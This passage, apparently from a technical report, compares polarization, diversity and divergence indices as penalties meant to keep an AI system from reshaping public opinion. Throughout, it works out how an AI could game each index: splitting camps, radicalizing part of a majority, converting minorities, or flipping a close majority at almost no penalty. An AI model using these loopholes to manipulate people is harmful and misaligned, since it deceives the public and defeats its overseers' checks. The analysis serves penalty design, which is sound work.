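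If the smallest possible group is one person, the first restriction disappears and each axiom corresponds to a simple condition on antagonism. Merging holds exactly when α > 0, and separation holds exactly when alienation f is convex, meaning each further step on the scale adds at least as much alienation as the last. Hollowing out sets an upper limit on α that depends on f. The limit of about 1.6 works for every convex f, and for squared distance it rises to about 1.9. So a designer can replace |xᵢ − xⱼ| with its square, or with an exponential function, and still satisfy all three axioms. Someone who believes alienation levels off at large distances can drop the separation axiom and keep the other two.

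Crespo and Raventós-Pujol argue that the wider choice is useful because the original index sometimes ranks populations in the wrong order. In one of their examples, the middle of three groups breaks up and its members move very close to the two outer groups. Most people would say the population has become more polarized, but the original index falls for any α of 0.3 or more.

An invented example shows why. A third of the population starts at each of 0, 0.5 and 1, then half of the central group moves to 0.05 and the other half to 0.95. At α = 1, the original index falls from 0.148 to 0.138. If the same people moved the last 0.05 and joined the outer groups, it would be 0.25. With squared distance, the move to 0.05 and 0.95 raises the index from 0.111 to 0.132, as it should, because squaring gives large distances enough weight to outweigh the effect of having more groups.

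Squaring the distance doesn't solve the splitting problem, though. In Aranda and colleagues' central split, the squared version still falls by 17 percent at α = 0.8. Splitting each camp by 0.01 still halves the index at α = 1, because the formula still treats people at slightly different positions as having nothing in common. Any index that satisfies the merging axiom has this weakness to some degree.

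### The continuous version

Duclos and colleagues had already tried to remove the sudden jump that occurs when two neighboring groups merge. They replaced the group shares with a density f, a smooth curve whose height shows how concentrated people are around each position:

I = ∫∫ f(x)^(1+α) f(y) |x − y| dx dy

A person's identification now depends on the height of the density curve at that person's position. The new axioms concern populations made up of separate, symmetric humps. If there is one hump, squeezing it towards its center must not raise the index. If there are three, squeezing the two outer ones, each towards its own center, must not lower it. If there are four, sliding the two inner ones outwards must raise it. A final axiom replaces Condition H.

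Duclos and colleagues prove that, given the general model of identification and alienation, the formula satisfies these axioms only if α lies between 0.25 and 1. Squeezing a hump reduces alienation within it but increases identification. The loss of alienation must outweigh the gain in identification when there is a single hump, which sets the upper limit on α, and the reverse must hold for two outer humps, which sets the lower limit.

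The choice of α within this range changes what a penalty would measure. If everyone moves towards the average so that all distances shrink by half, the index is multiplied by 0.5^(1−α). At α = 0.25 it falls by about 40 percent. At α = 1 it doesn't change at all, so an AI could halve every disagreement in the population, or double it if the scale had room, without changing the penalty. The discrete index, by contrast, halves for every α when all distances halve.

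Income data show that α also affects rankings. Duclos and colleagues calculated the index for 21 countries in 1989–1992. The United States and the United Kingdom had almost the same Gini coefficient, but British incomes had a clearer peak. At α = 0.25, the United States was slightly more polarized. At α = 1, the United Kingdom was the third most polarized of the 21 countries, and the United States was in the lower half.

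To calculate the index from a sample, a researcher has to estimate the density, usually by replacing each observation with a small bell curve and adding up the curves. Two fragments closer together than the width of these curves count almost as one group, which seems to prevent an AI from gaining anything by splitting a camp by 0.01. However, under the rule of thumb that Duclos and colleagues give, the width shrinks as the sample grows. For the two camps at 0.2 and 0.8 and α = 1, it is about 0.045 with 1,000 people and 0.0014 with a million. At the scale of a large chatbot, the fragments would therefore count as two groups again unless the designer fixed a minimum width, and even that would not help against wider splits. Esteban and Ray show that the continuous index, too, can fall when people begin to leave two inner humps for the extremes.

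Crespo and Raventós-Pujol point out that the proof for the continuous version also relies on arbitrarily small groups. They conjecture that without this assumption more indices would satisfy that version's axioms as well.

### Distance to a fully divided population

An alternative is to assume two groups instead of an arbitrary number. Esteban and Ray distinguish their notion of polarization from *bipolarization*, which divides people at the median and measures how far those on each side are from it. Under the usual bipolarization axioms, the index must rise if people on both sides move away from the median while the mean and median stay the same, so radicalizing half of each camp can never lower it.

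Economists developed the older indices of this kind for incomes, and some of them don't transfer well to opinions. One, by Wang and Tsui, divides each person's distance from the median by the median. In an example from Esteban and Ray, three equal groups at 0, 1 and 4 score 4/3, while their mirror image at 0, 3 and 4 scores 4/9. That difference is meaningless on an opinion scale, where the zero point is more or less arbitrary.

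The index that Lee and Sobel propose avoids this problem. It compares the population with one that is fully divided, with half of the people at each end of the scale. The comparison uses a Wasserstein distance, the least average movement that turns one distribution into another. Lee and Sobel prove that the cheapest way to reach full division is the obvious one, in which everyone below the median goes to the bottom of the scale and everyone above it goes to the top. If dᵢ is the distance that person i has to travel on a scale from 0 to 1, and n is a number of at least 1 called the *order*, then

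W = (average of dᵢⁿ)^(1/n)

I = 1 − 2^(1/n) × W

The factor 2^(1/n) makes the index run from 0 to 1. At order 1, the index is 1 minus twice the average distance to the ends. In B, that average is 0.2875, so the index is 0.425.

At order 1, gathering or splitting a camp doesn't change the index, as long as the camp's average stays the same and nobody crosses the median. The population at 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.9 scores 0.6, and so do the two camps at 0.2 and 0.8. An AI therefore gains nothing by splitting a camp. At order 2, long distances count for more, and the index rises from 0.68 to 0.72 when the camps gather. Splitting them again lowers the index, but only in proportion to how far people move, so a split of 0.01 barely lowers it.

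The order-1 index is 0 for every population in full agreement, but the order-2 index is 0 only when everyone agrees at one end of the scale, and it is 0.29 when everyone is neutral. Lee and Sobel consider this an advantage, because extreme opinions are more stable and harder to change than moderate ones. It would be a serious drawback in a level penalty, because once everyone is neutral, the AI can lower the penalty further only by moving some or all of them towards one extreme. If the AI starts from C and moves everyone one position up the scale, the variance stays the same but the order-2 index falls from 0.32 to 0.23. A level penalty would therefore reward the AI for turning a neutral population into supporters, while a change penalty would at least penalize the shift.

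The order also affects comparisons of real populations. Lee and Sobel applied the index to an 11-country survey on whether governments should make COVID-19 vaccination mandatory. The United States and the United Kingdom were the most polarized at both orders. France was more polarized than China at order 1 but less polarized at order 2, partly because French answers clustered mainly at one end of the scale, while Chinese answers clustered on both sides of the median.

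Lee and Sobel also let researchers use a dividing line other than the median, such as the neutral point. Doing so in a penalty would be a mistake, because a population that unanimously and firmly supports a proposal would get the highest possible score. With the line at neutral, the "fully divided" counterpart puts everyone above neutral at the top of the scale, where this population already is.

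### Minimal effort to consensus

Aranda and colleagues start from the opposite end and define polarization as resistance to agreement. Their *Minimal Effort to Consensus*, or MEC, is the least effort it would take to bring everyone to a single position y:

MEC = minimum over y of Σᵢ pᵢ^α |xᵢ − y|^β

Both exponents are at least 1. β controls how much harder a long move is than a short one. α again controls the influence of group size, but here group size is raised to the power α rather than 1 + α, so α = 2 in MEC corresponds to α = 1 in the Esteban–Ray index.

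In the basic case, with α = β = 1, the cheapest meeting point is the median, and MEC is the average distance from it. With α = 1 and β = 2, the cheapest point is the mean and MEC is the variance. One theorem links the basic case to full division. For a population whose shares add up to 1,

MEC = 1/2 − W

where W is the average distance to full division, as in Lee and Sobel's index at order 1. The proof is short. Let m be the median. Someone at x in the lower half is x away from the bottom of the scale and m − x away from the median, and these add up to m. For someone in the upper half, the two distances add up to 1 − m. Each half contains half the people, so the average total is m/2 + (1 − m)/2 = 1/2. A population is therefore exactly as far from agreement as it is close to full division, and Lee and Sobel's order-1 index is simply twice the basic MEC.

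The basic measure counts all movement towards the median equally, whoever moves, which can put the whole burden on a minority. If 49 people are at 0 and 52 are at 1, the median is 1, and the least effort is 49 units, with every member of the minority moving to the opposite extreme. Aranda and colleagues find this sociologically doubtful, and setting both exponents to 2 shifts the meeting point to about 0.53. But they also prove that the smaller of two unequal groups bears the greater share of the effort for any exponents. A designer who used MEC as a level penalty should therefore expect converting minorities to be the easiest way to reduce the penalty.

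The table compares the indices on the running example. M again has the same values as B. The last column shows how much larger a change penalty is for S than for C.

| Index | B and M | S | C | Penalty for S relative to C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Esteban–Ray, α = 1 | 0.067 | 0.137 | 0.022 | 1.6 |
| Lee and Sobel, order 1 | 0.425 | 0.825 | 0.050 | 1.1 |
| Lee and Sobel, order 2 | 0.532 | 0.763 | 0.320 | 1.1 |
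| MEC, α = β = 2 | 0.009 | 0.061 | 0.0003 | 5.7 |

A designer who is as worried about homogenization as about conflict would do better with one of Lee and Sobel's versions. MEC with both exponents at 2 is already close to zero for B, so it can fall only slightly when opinion collapses.

### Radicalizing a fragment

Aranda and colleagues prove that MEC satisfies the separation and hollowing-out axioms for all permitted exponents, and the merging axiom exactly when α is greater than 1. MEC also rises in the example where splitting the central group lowers the Esteban–Ray index. The central group is at the meeting point and contributes no effort, so splitting it can only add effort.

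MEC does fall when groups away from the meeting point split. With α = β = 2, dividing each of the camps at 0.2 and 0.8 into two equal groups 0.01 apart halves both the Esteban–Ray index and MEC, which drops from 0.045 to 0.0225. The designer has to choose between an index that rises when groups consolidate and one that an AI can't lower by splitting them.

A worked example in the paper shows what this means for radicalization. Of 100 people, 40 are at 0.25 and 60 are at 0.75. With two groups and both exponents at 2, MEC is

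(40² × 60²) / (40² + 60²) × 0.5² ≈ 276.9

If k of the 60 supporters move to the extreme at 1, MEC falls at first. With k = 1 it drops to 274.2, although the only person who moved has become more extreme. Plain variance, with α = 1, rises. MEC falls because it squares group sizes. When nine people leave, the supporters' total weight falls from 60² = 3,600 to 51² + 9² = 2,682, which outweighs the extra distance. MEC reaches its minimum at about k = 9, where it is roughly 263, 5 percent below where it started.

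To find where MEC returns to its starting value, Aranda and colleagues show that the sign of the change depends on a cubic polynomial:

325k³ − 39,000k² + 5,050,000k − 76,800,000

It is negative for small k and has a single root between 0 and 60, at about 17.156, so up to 17 of the 60 supporters can become extremists without raising measured polarization above its original level. Moving all 60 does raise it, and the paper proves that shifting an entire group away from the meeting point increases MEC, except in one special case when β = 1.

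Under a level penalty, the best strategy for an AI that benefits from radical users would be to radicalize some of the majority and leave the rest where they were. A change penalty would penalize the dip along the way but would be zero at the tipping point, where more than a quarter of the supporters are at the extreme. The Esteban–Ray index at α = 1 allows even more radicalization. In the same population, it starts at 0.12 and returns to that value only after about 31 of the 60 supporters have moved to the extreme.

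## Theory: entropy and Simpson diversity

The variance, the Esteban–Ray index and related indices all require numbers for how far apart opinions are. Ecologists often lack such numbers. They know what share of a forest's trees belongs to each species, but have no obvious measure of how different an oak is from a beech. Their two standard indices, Shannon entropy and Simpson diversity, use only the shares. Applied to opinions, they measure how evenly people are spread over the available positions, so they are natural candidates for a designer worried about homogenization.

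### Shannon entropy

The mathematician Claude Shannon introduced entropy to measure how uncertain someone is about the next symbol in a message. For opinions, it measures how uncertain we are about the position of a person picked at random:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

With the natural logarithm, the unit is the *nat*. Entropy is 0 when everyone agrees and highest when all positions are equally common. For five positions the maximum is ln 5, or 1.61 nats.

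Shannon derived the formula from three requirements. Small changes in the shares should change H only slightly. When all options are equally likely, H should increase with the number of options. If a choice is split into two stages, H should equal the entropy of the first stage plus the average entropy of the possible second stages, weighted by how often each occurs. Apart from the choice of unit, no other formula meets all three requirements.

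Baseline B from the running example illustrates the third requirement. The split into people who are against, neutral and in favor, with shares of 50, 30 and 20 percent, has an entropy of 1.03 nats. Splitting the opponents and supporters by how firmly they hold their view adds 0.36 nats, for a total of 1.39. A survey with three bins would measure only the first part.

### Simpson diversity

Simpson (1949), in *Measurement of Diversity*, proposed a simpler quantity, the sum of the squared shares:

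λ = Σ pᵢ²

Simpson's λ is the probability that two people picked at random hold the same position. Simpson called it a measure of concentration. It runs from 1/n, when n positions are equally common, to 1, when everyone agrees. *Simpson diversity* is 1 − λ, the probability that the two people differ. In B, λ is 0.01 + 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.0225 + 0.0025 = 0.285, so Simpson diversity is 0.715.

### Effective numbers of opinions

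Neither index is proportional to what most people would call diversity. If a population goes from 100 equally common opinions to 50, half of its opinions have disappeared, but Simpson diversity falls only from 0.99 to 0.98. Hill (1973), in *Diversity and evenness*, put both indices, along with a plain count of species, on a common footing as *effective numbers*. An effective number is the number of equally common species (here, opinions) that would give the same index value. The general formula is

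D_q = (Σ pᵢ^q)^(1/(1−q))

where the *order* q controls how little rare opinions count. At q = 0 the formula counts the occupied positions. As q approaches 1 it becomes e^H, and at q = 2 it is 1/λ.

| | B, M and S | C | Even spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy (nats) | 1.39 | 0.39 | 1.61 |
| Simpson diversity | 0.715 | 0.185 | 0.800 |
| Effective number, q = 0 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Effective number, q = 1 | 4.02 | 1.48 | 5 |
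| Effective number, q = 2 | 3.51 | 1.23 | 5 |

The last column shows a population with 20 percent at each of the five positions. At order 1, C, where 90 percent are neutral, has a diversity equivalent to about 1.5 equally common opinions.

Converting an index into an effective number changes the size of the penalty, and therefore how much task reward the system will give up to avoid it, but never changes which of two populations is more diverse. The choice of the order q matters more. At q = 0, one person at an otherwise empty position counts as much as a million people, so an AI that had produced C could raise the effective number back to 5 by recruiting one firm opponent and one firm supporter.

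### The order of the positions

B, M and S share a column because they use the same five percentages, and neither index depends on which percentage belongs to which position. The 120 possible arrangements of those percentages have variances from about 0.06 to 0.19, and S has the highest. A change penalty on entropy or Simpson diversity is zero for every arrangement. Of the three shifts in the running example, only C incurs a penalty, so an AI could move 70 percent of the population to the two extremes without being penalized.

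For opinions with no natural order, such as party preference, this is an advantage, because entropy needs only the vote shares.

Entropy also does not reliably distinguish a divided population from an undecided one. A 50–50 result can come from two firm camps or from people who would each answer differently tomorrow. *The Silicon Society Cookbook* (2026), a paper on simulating societies of language models, uses entropy to pick survey questions that divide the simulated population, but acknowledges that this method may select for indecisiveness instead.

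*Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models* (2025) measures this uncertainty as the entropy of each simulated person's possible answers. Agents with the same average opinion could have quite different entropies, and the later shifts of the more uncertain agents tended to vary more. With such data, a researcher can subtract the average individual entropy from the entropy of the pooled answers to find how much comes from differences between people. An ordinary survey records one answer per person, so it can't separate these differences from individual uncertainty.

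### When more diversity means more division

A designer who wants to preserve diversity could use a level penalty with a minus sign, K = −H, which rewards the system for raising entropy. This penalty is lowest at the even spread. Going from B to the even spread raises the share of people at the two extremes from 15 to 40 percent, the variance from 0.064 to 0.125, and the Esteban–Ray index at α = 1 from 0.067 to 0.080.

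Rewarding entropy creates an incentive to radicalize people from the first step. When a few people move from a position with share p to one with share r, entropy rises in proportion to ln(p/r). In B, the single step along the scale that raises entropy most is from mild to firm opposition, at ln(40/10) = 1.39, followed by mild to firm support, at ln(15/5) = 1.10. Moving neutral people to mild support gives only ln(30/15) = 0.69. Many opinion distributions have few people at the ends, so an entropy-seeking system would find its rarest positions there.

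Fixing the average opinion would do little to prevent this. Eguchi (2026), in *An information-geometric framework for mapping maximum potential biodiversity*, compares an ecological community with the most diverse one that local constraints would allow, for example with a weighted average held at its observed value. Likewise, the most diverse version of B with the average opinion held at 0.41 has 28 percent of people firmly against and 14 percent firmly in favor. Its variance is 0.120, almost as high as for the even spread.

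If the designer instead treats entropy as disagreement and penalizes high levels of it, full agreement on any position scores best. But the system also gains by splitting the population into two equal camps at opposite ends of the scale. That population has the highest possible variance, yet its entropy is only 0.69, half of B's. A change penalty removes both incentives but leaves S unpenalized.

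### Rao's quadratic entropy

*Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann et al., 2026) uses a standard division of diversity into three components: *variety*, the number of categories; *balance*, how evenly the population fills them; and *disparity*, how different the categories are from one another. Entropy and Simpson diversity cover only variety and balance, so the obvious repair is to include the distance between categories.

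The statistician C. R. Rao added disparity. In *Diversity and Dissimilarity Coefficients* (Rao, 1980), diversity is the average difference between two individuals drawn at random:

Q = Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢ pⱼ dᵢⱼ

Here dᵢⱼ is the difference between positions i and j, which the researcher chooses to suit the problem. Ecologists call Q *Rao's quadratic entropy*. Depending on the choice of d, it turns into one of three familiar indices:

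- If d is 1 for any two different positions, Q is Simpson diversity.
- If d is the absolute distance |xᵢ − xⱼ|, Q is the Esteban–Ray sum at α = 0.
- If d is the squared distance (xᵢ − xⱼ)², Q is twice the variance.

The last result, already noted for the variance, follows from multiplying out the square. The two squared terms each contribute Σ pᵢxᵢ², and the cross term contributes −2μ², so

Q = 2(Σ pᵢxᵢ² − μ²) = 2 × variance

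Eguchi points out that two communities can have the same Hill numbers but different values of Q if the species in one are more alike. B and S are such a pair. With absolute distance, Q is 0.274 for B and 0.474 for S, so a change penalty is now nonzero for the split. It is nearly the same for the collapse, since Q falls to 0.048 for C. The penalty for M is still zero.

But Rao's index is much worse than entropy as a reward. *Information Geometry for Maximum Diversity Distributions* (2024) shows that the community with the highest Q can lack some species entirely. On an opinion scale, with either absolute or squared distance, Q is highest when half the population is at each end and nobody is in between. Rewarding an AI for this kind of diversity in political opinion would therefore favor complete polarization, even though an ecologist might accept that very different species make a community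 more diverse than similar ones do.

### Counting similar opinions as partly the same

Leinster and Cobbold, in *Measuring diversity*, combine distances with effective numbers. Their formula takes a similarity Zᵢⱼ between each pair of positions, from 0 for nothing in common to 1 for identical. The average similarity between someone at position i and a random member of the population is

(Zp)ᵢ = Σⱼ Zᵢⱼ pⱼ

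which they call the ordinariness of i. Diversity of order q is then

D_q = (Σ pᵢ (Zp)ᵢ^(q−1))^(1/(1−q))

If different positions have zero similarity, (Zp)ᵢ equals pᵢ and the formula gives the Hill numbers. At order 2, the formula equals 1/(1 − Q), where Q uses the distances d = 1 − Z.

Accounting for similarity between species can reverse a diversity ranking. Leinster and Cobbold reanalyze counts of six butterfly species in the canopy and understorey of an Ecuadorian rainforest. When they treat all species as equally different, the canopy looks at least as diverse as the understorey at every order. But most canopy butterflies belong to a single genus. When they assign a similarity of 0.5 to species of the same genus, the understorey is more diverse for any order above about 1.

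The formula also largely prevents an AI from lowering its penalty by splitting a camp into groups with nearly identical opinions, which works under both ordinary entropy and the Esteban–Ray index. It does this by counting nearly identical opinions as nearly one opinion. When an AI splits the two camps at 0.2 and 0.8 into halves 0.01 apart, and the bins are fine enough to separate the halves, the effective number of opinions under ordinary entropy doubles from 2 to 4. With a similarity that halves for every 0.25 of distance, the order-2 diversity rises only from 1.68 to 1.70.

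Here are the results for the running example, with the same similarity rule in the last row.

| Index | B and M | S | C | Even spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rao, absolute distance | 0.274 | 0.474 | 0.048 | 0.400 |
| Rao, squared distance | 0.128 | 0.378 | 0.013 | 0.250 |
| Leinster–Cobbold, order 2 | 1.79 | 2.25 | 1.10 | 2.25 |

S and the even spread have exactly the same value in the last row. S loses diversity because its people are concentrated in two positions and gains it because those positions are far apart, and here the two effects cancel out. A system under a change penalty could therefore move the population from one distribution to the other and back without incurring any penalty.

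Rewarding this kind of diversity still favors the extremes, though less than rewarding Rao's index does. Leinster and Meckes (2015), in *Maximizing diversity in biology and beyond*, observe that the even spread no longer has the highest diversity once similarity counts. They also prove that the same distribution is the most diverse at every order q, so changing q would not help. If similarity halves with each step on the five-point scale, that distribution has 29 percent of people at each end and 14 percent at each of the three middle positions. People at the ends have neighbors on only one side, which makes their opinions less ordinary. The distribution's variance is 0.161, two and a half times that of B.

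Leinster and Cobbold accept that no single set of similarities is correct, and argue that diversity depends on which characteristics matter to the person measuring it. That is reasonable in ecology, but in a penalty, the choice of similarities determines how the system may change people's opinions.

### Diversity in the output of language models

Research on language models uses several of these indices, mostly to check whether the models' own output is becoming uniform. Researchers can measure spread directly when answers are on a numerical scale. Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, compared OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini with a large American survey on 84 policy questions. The standard deviation of the model's answers was consistently too low when it answered as one simulated person at a time, and slightly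 too high when it predicted the whole distribution at once.

Free text has no such scale. Researchers usually either sort statements into categories and count the statements in each, or turn each text into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measure distances between embeddings. The two approaches can lead to different conclusions.

In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) took the first route. They collected 1.7 million responses from 27 language models on 155 topics, broke them into 70 million claims, grouped claims that imply each other, and calculated the Hill number of order 1. Diversity mostly increased with each model generation. Smaller models were more diverse than larger ones, and giving a model search results raised its diversity by about 70 percent on average. All the models were still less diverse than an ordinary web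 search, which scored 3,110 effective claims per topic, compared with 2,621 for the most diverse model, GPT-5.

Wright and colleagues repeated the analysis with the average similarity between the embeddings of whole responses, which is in effect one minus Rao's index. Web search still scored as more diverse, but the effects of model size and search results disappeared, and so did most of the improvement over time. The index may not explain all of these differences, because the unit also changed from claims to responses. But they do show one reason to distrust embedding distances for opinions. The statement that Claude Shannon is the father of information theory and the statement that he is not have a similarity of 0.94. An index built on such distances could treat supporters and opponents of a proposal as holding nearly the same opinion.

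A cleaner comparison comes from Yao (2026), in *More Is Not More*, because it applies three indices to the same extracted opinions. Seven models answered 100 open-ended questions, with or without an assigned persona. They answered in a single reply, in a longer interview, or in a group discussion among several simulated people. The indices were:

- the average distance between opinions, which is close to Rao's index
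- the number of clusters of similar opinions, which is an effective number of order 0
- the *Vendi Score*, an effective number calculated from the entropy of the similarity matrix's eigenvalues

Personas raised diversity, but how much the gain varied by format depends on the index. Going from no persona to a detailed biography increased the average distance by 12 to 14 percent in all three formats, while the number of clusters rose by 82 percent in interviews, 46 percent in single replies and only 15 percent in group discussions. Whether interviews are more diverse than group discussions also depends on the index. Interviews had more clusters and a higher Vendi Score for all seven models, but neither format had a higher average distance for every model.

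Su and colleagues tested 21 embedding-based measures on data in which they changed variety, balance and disparity one at a time. Average distance, the most widely used measure, did worse than several alternatives on all three components. It did poorly on variety partly because it rises little once there are already many groups. If all groups are equally large and equally far apart, going from 10 groups to 50 raises the average distance by only 9 percent, for the same reason that Simpson diversity barely changes between 50 opinions and 100.

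Even a well-chosen diversity index may barely change when content does. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) followed conversations between language models over 1,000 rounds. On a scale from 0.1 to 1, their Vendi Score fell only from 0.716 to 0.696 between the early and late phases. The paper's main measure was the distance between what the models were saying and what they had said at the start. Public opinion, like a conversation, can move far from its starting point and remain just as varied.

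## Theory: KL divergence and Wasserstein distance from a baseline

Almost every index described so far gives the baseline B and its mirror image M the same value, even though the distance between B and M is greater than zero. The best-known candidates for a distance penalty are the KL divergence, which compares the share of people at each position, and the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far people would have to move along the opinion scale.

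### KL divergence

Let pᵢ be the current share of people at position i and bᵢ the baseline share. The KL divergence of P relative to B, named after Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler, is

KL(P‖B) = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / bᵢ)

KL divergence is how much more surprising people's answers are, on average, to someone who still expects opinions to follow B than to someone who knows the new distribution P. Like entropy, it is measured in nats.

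In the mirror M, the share of mild supporters rises from 15 to 40 percent, which contributes 0.40 × ln(40/15) = 0.39. Firm supporters rise from 5 to 10 percent and add 0.07. The shrinking groups of opponents together contribute −0.18, and the neutral share is unchanged, so the total is 0.28 nats. The same calculation gives 0.86 for the split S and 0.83 for the collapse C.

Because the formula uses ratios, KL divergence rises fastest when people move to a position that few others hold. Starting from B, KL divergence is 0.03 if 10 percent of the population moves from mild opposition to neutral, but 0.11 if 10 percent moves from mild to firm support, because firm supporters triple from 5 to 15 percent. In a population with few extremists, a KL penalty therefore discourages radicalization more than moderation. In a population like S, where only 5 percent are neutral, it would discourage moderation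 more.

The formula for KL divergence ignores the distances between positions. *Estimating Numerical Distributions under Local Differential Privacy* (2019) illustrates this with four ordered categories. If 70 percent of people are in the first category and 10 percent in each of the others, an estimate that swaps the first category with the second has the same KL divergence from the truth as one that swaps the first with the fourth. Both come to 1.17 nats, although the second error puts people three times as far from their true category. Ignoring distance is harmless for party preference, but on an opinion scale it means that the penalty for persuading firm opponents to become mild opponents can be the same as for making them firm supporters.

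### Empty positions and the Jensen–Shannon divergence

The two directions of KL divergence can give different results. KL(B‖P) averages over the baseline population instead of the current one:

KL(B‖P) = Σ bᵢ ln(bᵢ / pᵢ)

The direction of the KL divergence makes no difference for M and S, because each only swaps pairs of B's percentages. For C, however, KL(B‖C) is infinite, because 10% of the baseline population is firmly against the proposal and nobody in C is, which produces the term 0.10 × ln(0.10/0). KL(C‖B) is finite, because a position that is empty in the first distribution adds nothing to the sum.

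The size of the penalty KL(B‖C) would depend on a few people, though a designer might welcome an infinite penalty for wiping out an opinion. If one person in a thousand remained at each end of C, KL(B‖C) would be 1.32. With one person in a million at each end, it would be 2.36, although the two populations are practically the same. The other direction, KL(P‖B), becomes infinite when someone adopts an opinion that nobody held in the baseline. If C were the baseline, a single firm supporter would make it infinite.

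The *Jensen–Shannon divergence* avoids this by comparing each distribution with their average, A = (P + B)/2:

JS(P, B) = ½ KL(P‖A) + ½ KL(B‖A)

*Metrization of powers of the Jensen-Shannon divergence* (2023) explains that this divergence is always defined, because any position occupied in P or B is also occupied in A. Swapping P and B does not change it. The paper gives an equivalent formula, the entropy of the average distribution minus the average entropy of P and B. The values are 0.07 for M, 0.20 for S and 0.22 for C.

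Jensen–Shannon divergence has a maximum of ln 2, or about 0.69, which it reaches whenever the two distributions have no position in common. *Wasserstein GAN* (2017), a paper on training image generators, shows that it then stays at ln 2 however far apart the distributions are. Suppose everyone starts out neutral and an AI makes everyone mildly in favor. The penalty is already at its maximum, so moving everyone on to firm support would not increase it.

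### Wasserstein distance from cumulative shares

*Wasserstein-1* is the smallest average distance people would have to move to turn one distribution into another. We used it earlier to compare a population with a fully divided one. For any two distributions on a single scale, we can calculate it from their *cumulative shares*, the percentages of people at or below each position.

| | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
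|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline B | 10 | 50 | 80 | 95 | 100 |
| Mirror M | 5 | 20 | 50 | 90 | 100 |
| Split S | 40 | 50 | 55 | 70 | 100 |
| Collapse C | 0 | 5 | 95 | 100 | 100 |

In B, 50 percent of people are at 0.25 or below. In M, only 20 percent are, so at least 30 percent of the population must have crossed the gap between 0.25 and 0.5. The same subtraction gives the net flow across every gap. Multiplying each flow by the width of its gap and adding up gives

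W₁(P, B) = Σ (width of gap) × |difference in cumulative shares|

For M, this is 0.25 × (0.05 + 0.30 + 0.30 + 0.05) = 0.175. For S, it is 0.25 × (0.30 + 0 + 0.25 + 0.25) = 0.200, and for C, 0.25 × (0.10 + 0.45 + 0.15 + 0.05) = 0.188.

The gaps between neighboring categories can be unequal. *Regression models for ordinal compositional data* (2026) gives each gap its own width. Someone has to choose the widths, as with any opinion scale.

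Researchers already use Wasserstein-1 to compare opinion distributions. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023) uses it to compare language models' survey answers with those of Americans, because most of the answer options have a natural order. The paper divides the distance by its largest possible value, which is equivalent to placing the answers on a scale from 0 to 1. It excludes refusals, which have no place on such a scale. A penalty that also excluded refusals would not detect an AI that made people unwilling to answer.

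Adding up flows works only for a single scale. For opinions on several issues at once, Wu (2026) notes in *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances* that there is no comparable formula based on cumulative shares. Finding the least movement then becomes an optimization problem.

### Similar penalties for very different shifts

With the weight of 10 used earlier, a Wasserstein-1 penalty would be 1.75 for M, 2.00 for S and 1.88 for C. These values are close because the distance multiplies how many people move by how far they move. A small difference in task reward would therefore determine which of the three the system brings about.

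| | Smallest share of people who must move | Their average movement | Wasserstein-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror M | 30% | 0.58 | 0.175 |
| Split S | 55% | 0.36 | 0.200 |
| Collapse C | 60% | 0.31 | 0.188 |

The first column is itself a distance, the *total variation distance*. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) describes it as a Wasserstein distance in which all categories are equally far apart, and recommends it for answers with no order. It penalizes M about half as much as the other two shifts. KL divergence penalizes M a third as much as the others, and Jensen–Shannon divergence is also lowest for M. If all three shifts gave the same task reward, a system under any of these penalties would choose M, which reverses the majority.

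Reversing a majority can incur an even smaller penalty when opinion is closely divided. Suppose 51 percent of people are at 0.4 and 49 percent are at 0.6. If 2 percent of the population moves from the first group to the second, the other side wins a referendum, but Wasserstein-1 is only 0.004 and KL divergence is below 0.001. Both correctly measure how much opinion moved, but a designer who fears that an AI will decide public questions cares mainly about where it moved.

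### The least movement and the actual movement

Wasserstein-1 is the smallest average movement that could have produced the change, but people may have moved much more. A shift from B to M requires an average movement of at least 0.175. M would also result if everyone switched to the mirror image of their old opinion, with firm opponents becoming firm supporters and vice versa, but the average movement would then be 0.425.

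People can also trade places, which leaves the distance at zero. If the distribution is B both before and after, they could still have moved by as much as 0.425 on average. *The Impact of Recommendation Systems on Opinion Dynamics* (2023) similarly finds that, in a simulated population, effects on individual users differ from the effect on the distribution as a whole.

To measure how far individuals moved, a researcher has to survey the same people twice. A penalty on the average individual change would then detect people swapping opinions, but it would also penalize ordinary changes of mind and careless survey answers, which largely cancel out in the distribution. Wasserstein-1 is a lower bound on that average, which is useful if the designer wants to avoid false alarms. When it is 0.2, people's recorded opinions must have moved by at least 0.2 on average.

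### Order 1 and order 2

Like Lee and Sobel's index, the order-2 Wasserstein distance squares each person's movement, averages the squares and takes the square root. On a single scale, the optimal plan ranks people by opinion in both distributions and matches them by rank. The order-2 distance equals the order-1 distance if everyone in this plan moves equally far, and is larger otherwise.

Suppose everyone is firmly against a proposal. An AI could move the whole population 0.1 up the scale, or it could turn a tenth of the population into firm supporters and leave the rest unchanged. The order-1 Wasserstein distance is 0.1 in both cases. The order-2 distance is 0.1 in the first case and 0.32 in the second, so a penalty on the order-2 distance gives more protection against an AI that radicalizes a small group.

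This protection weakens when other people hold opinions in between. The shift from B to M could come from 30 percent of people moving a long way, as in the table above, or from 70 percent moving up one position. Both plans have the same transport cost under order 1. Many short moves have a lower cost under order 2, so the order 2 distance is calculated from the second plan even if the first is what happened.

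In the running example, order 2 separates the three shifts only slightly better, at 0.209 for M, 0.250 for S and 0.230 for C. However, its square has a useful property that the mathematician Maurice Fréchet described in 1957, according to Wu. If μ is the mean and σ the standard deviation, then

W₂² = (μ_P − μ_B)² + (σ_P − σ_B)² + 2σ_Pσ_B(1 − ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between the two sets of opinions after each is sorted and matched by rank. *Basic statistics for probabilistic symbolic variables* (2011) interprets it as a measure of how similar the two distributions' shapes are. The three terms are the parts of the squared distance due to changes in average opinion, spread and shape.

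| | Order-2 distance | From the mean | From the spread | From the shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror M | 0.209 | 70% | 0% | 30% |
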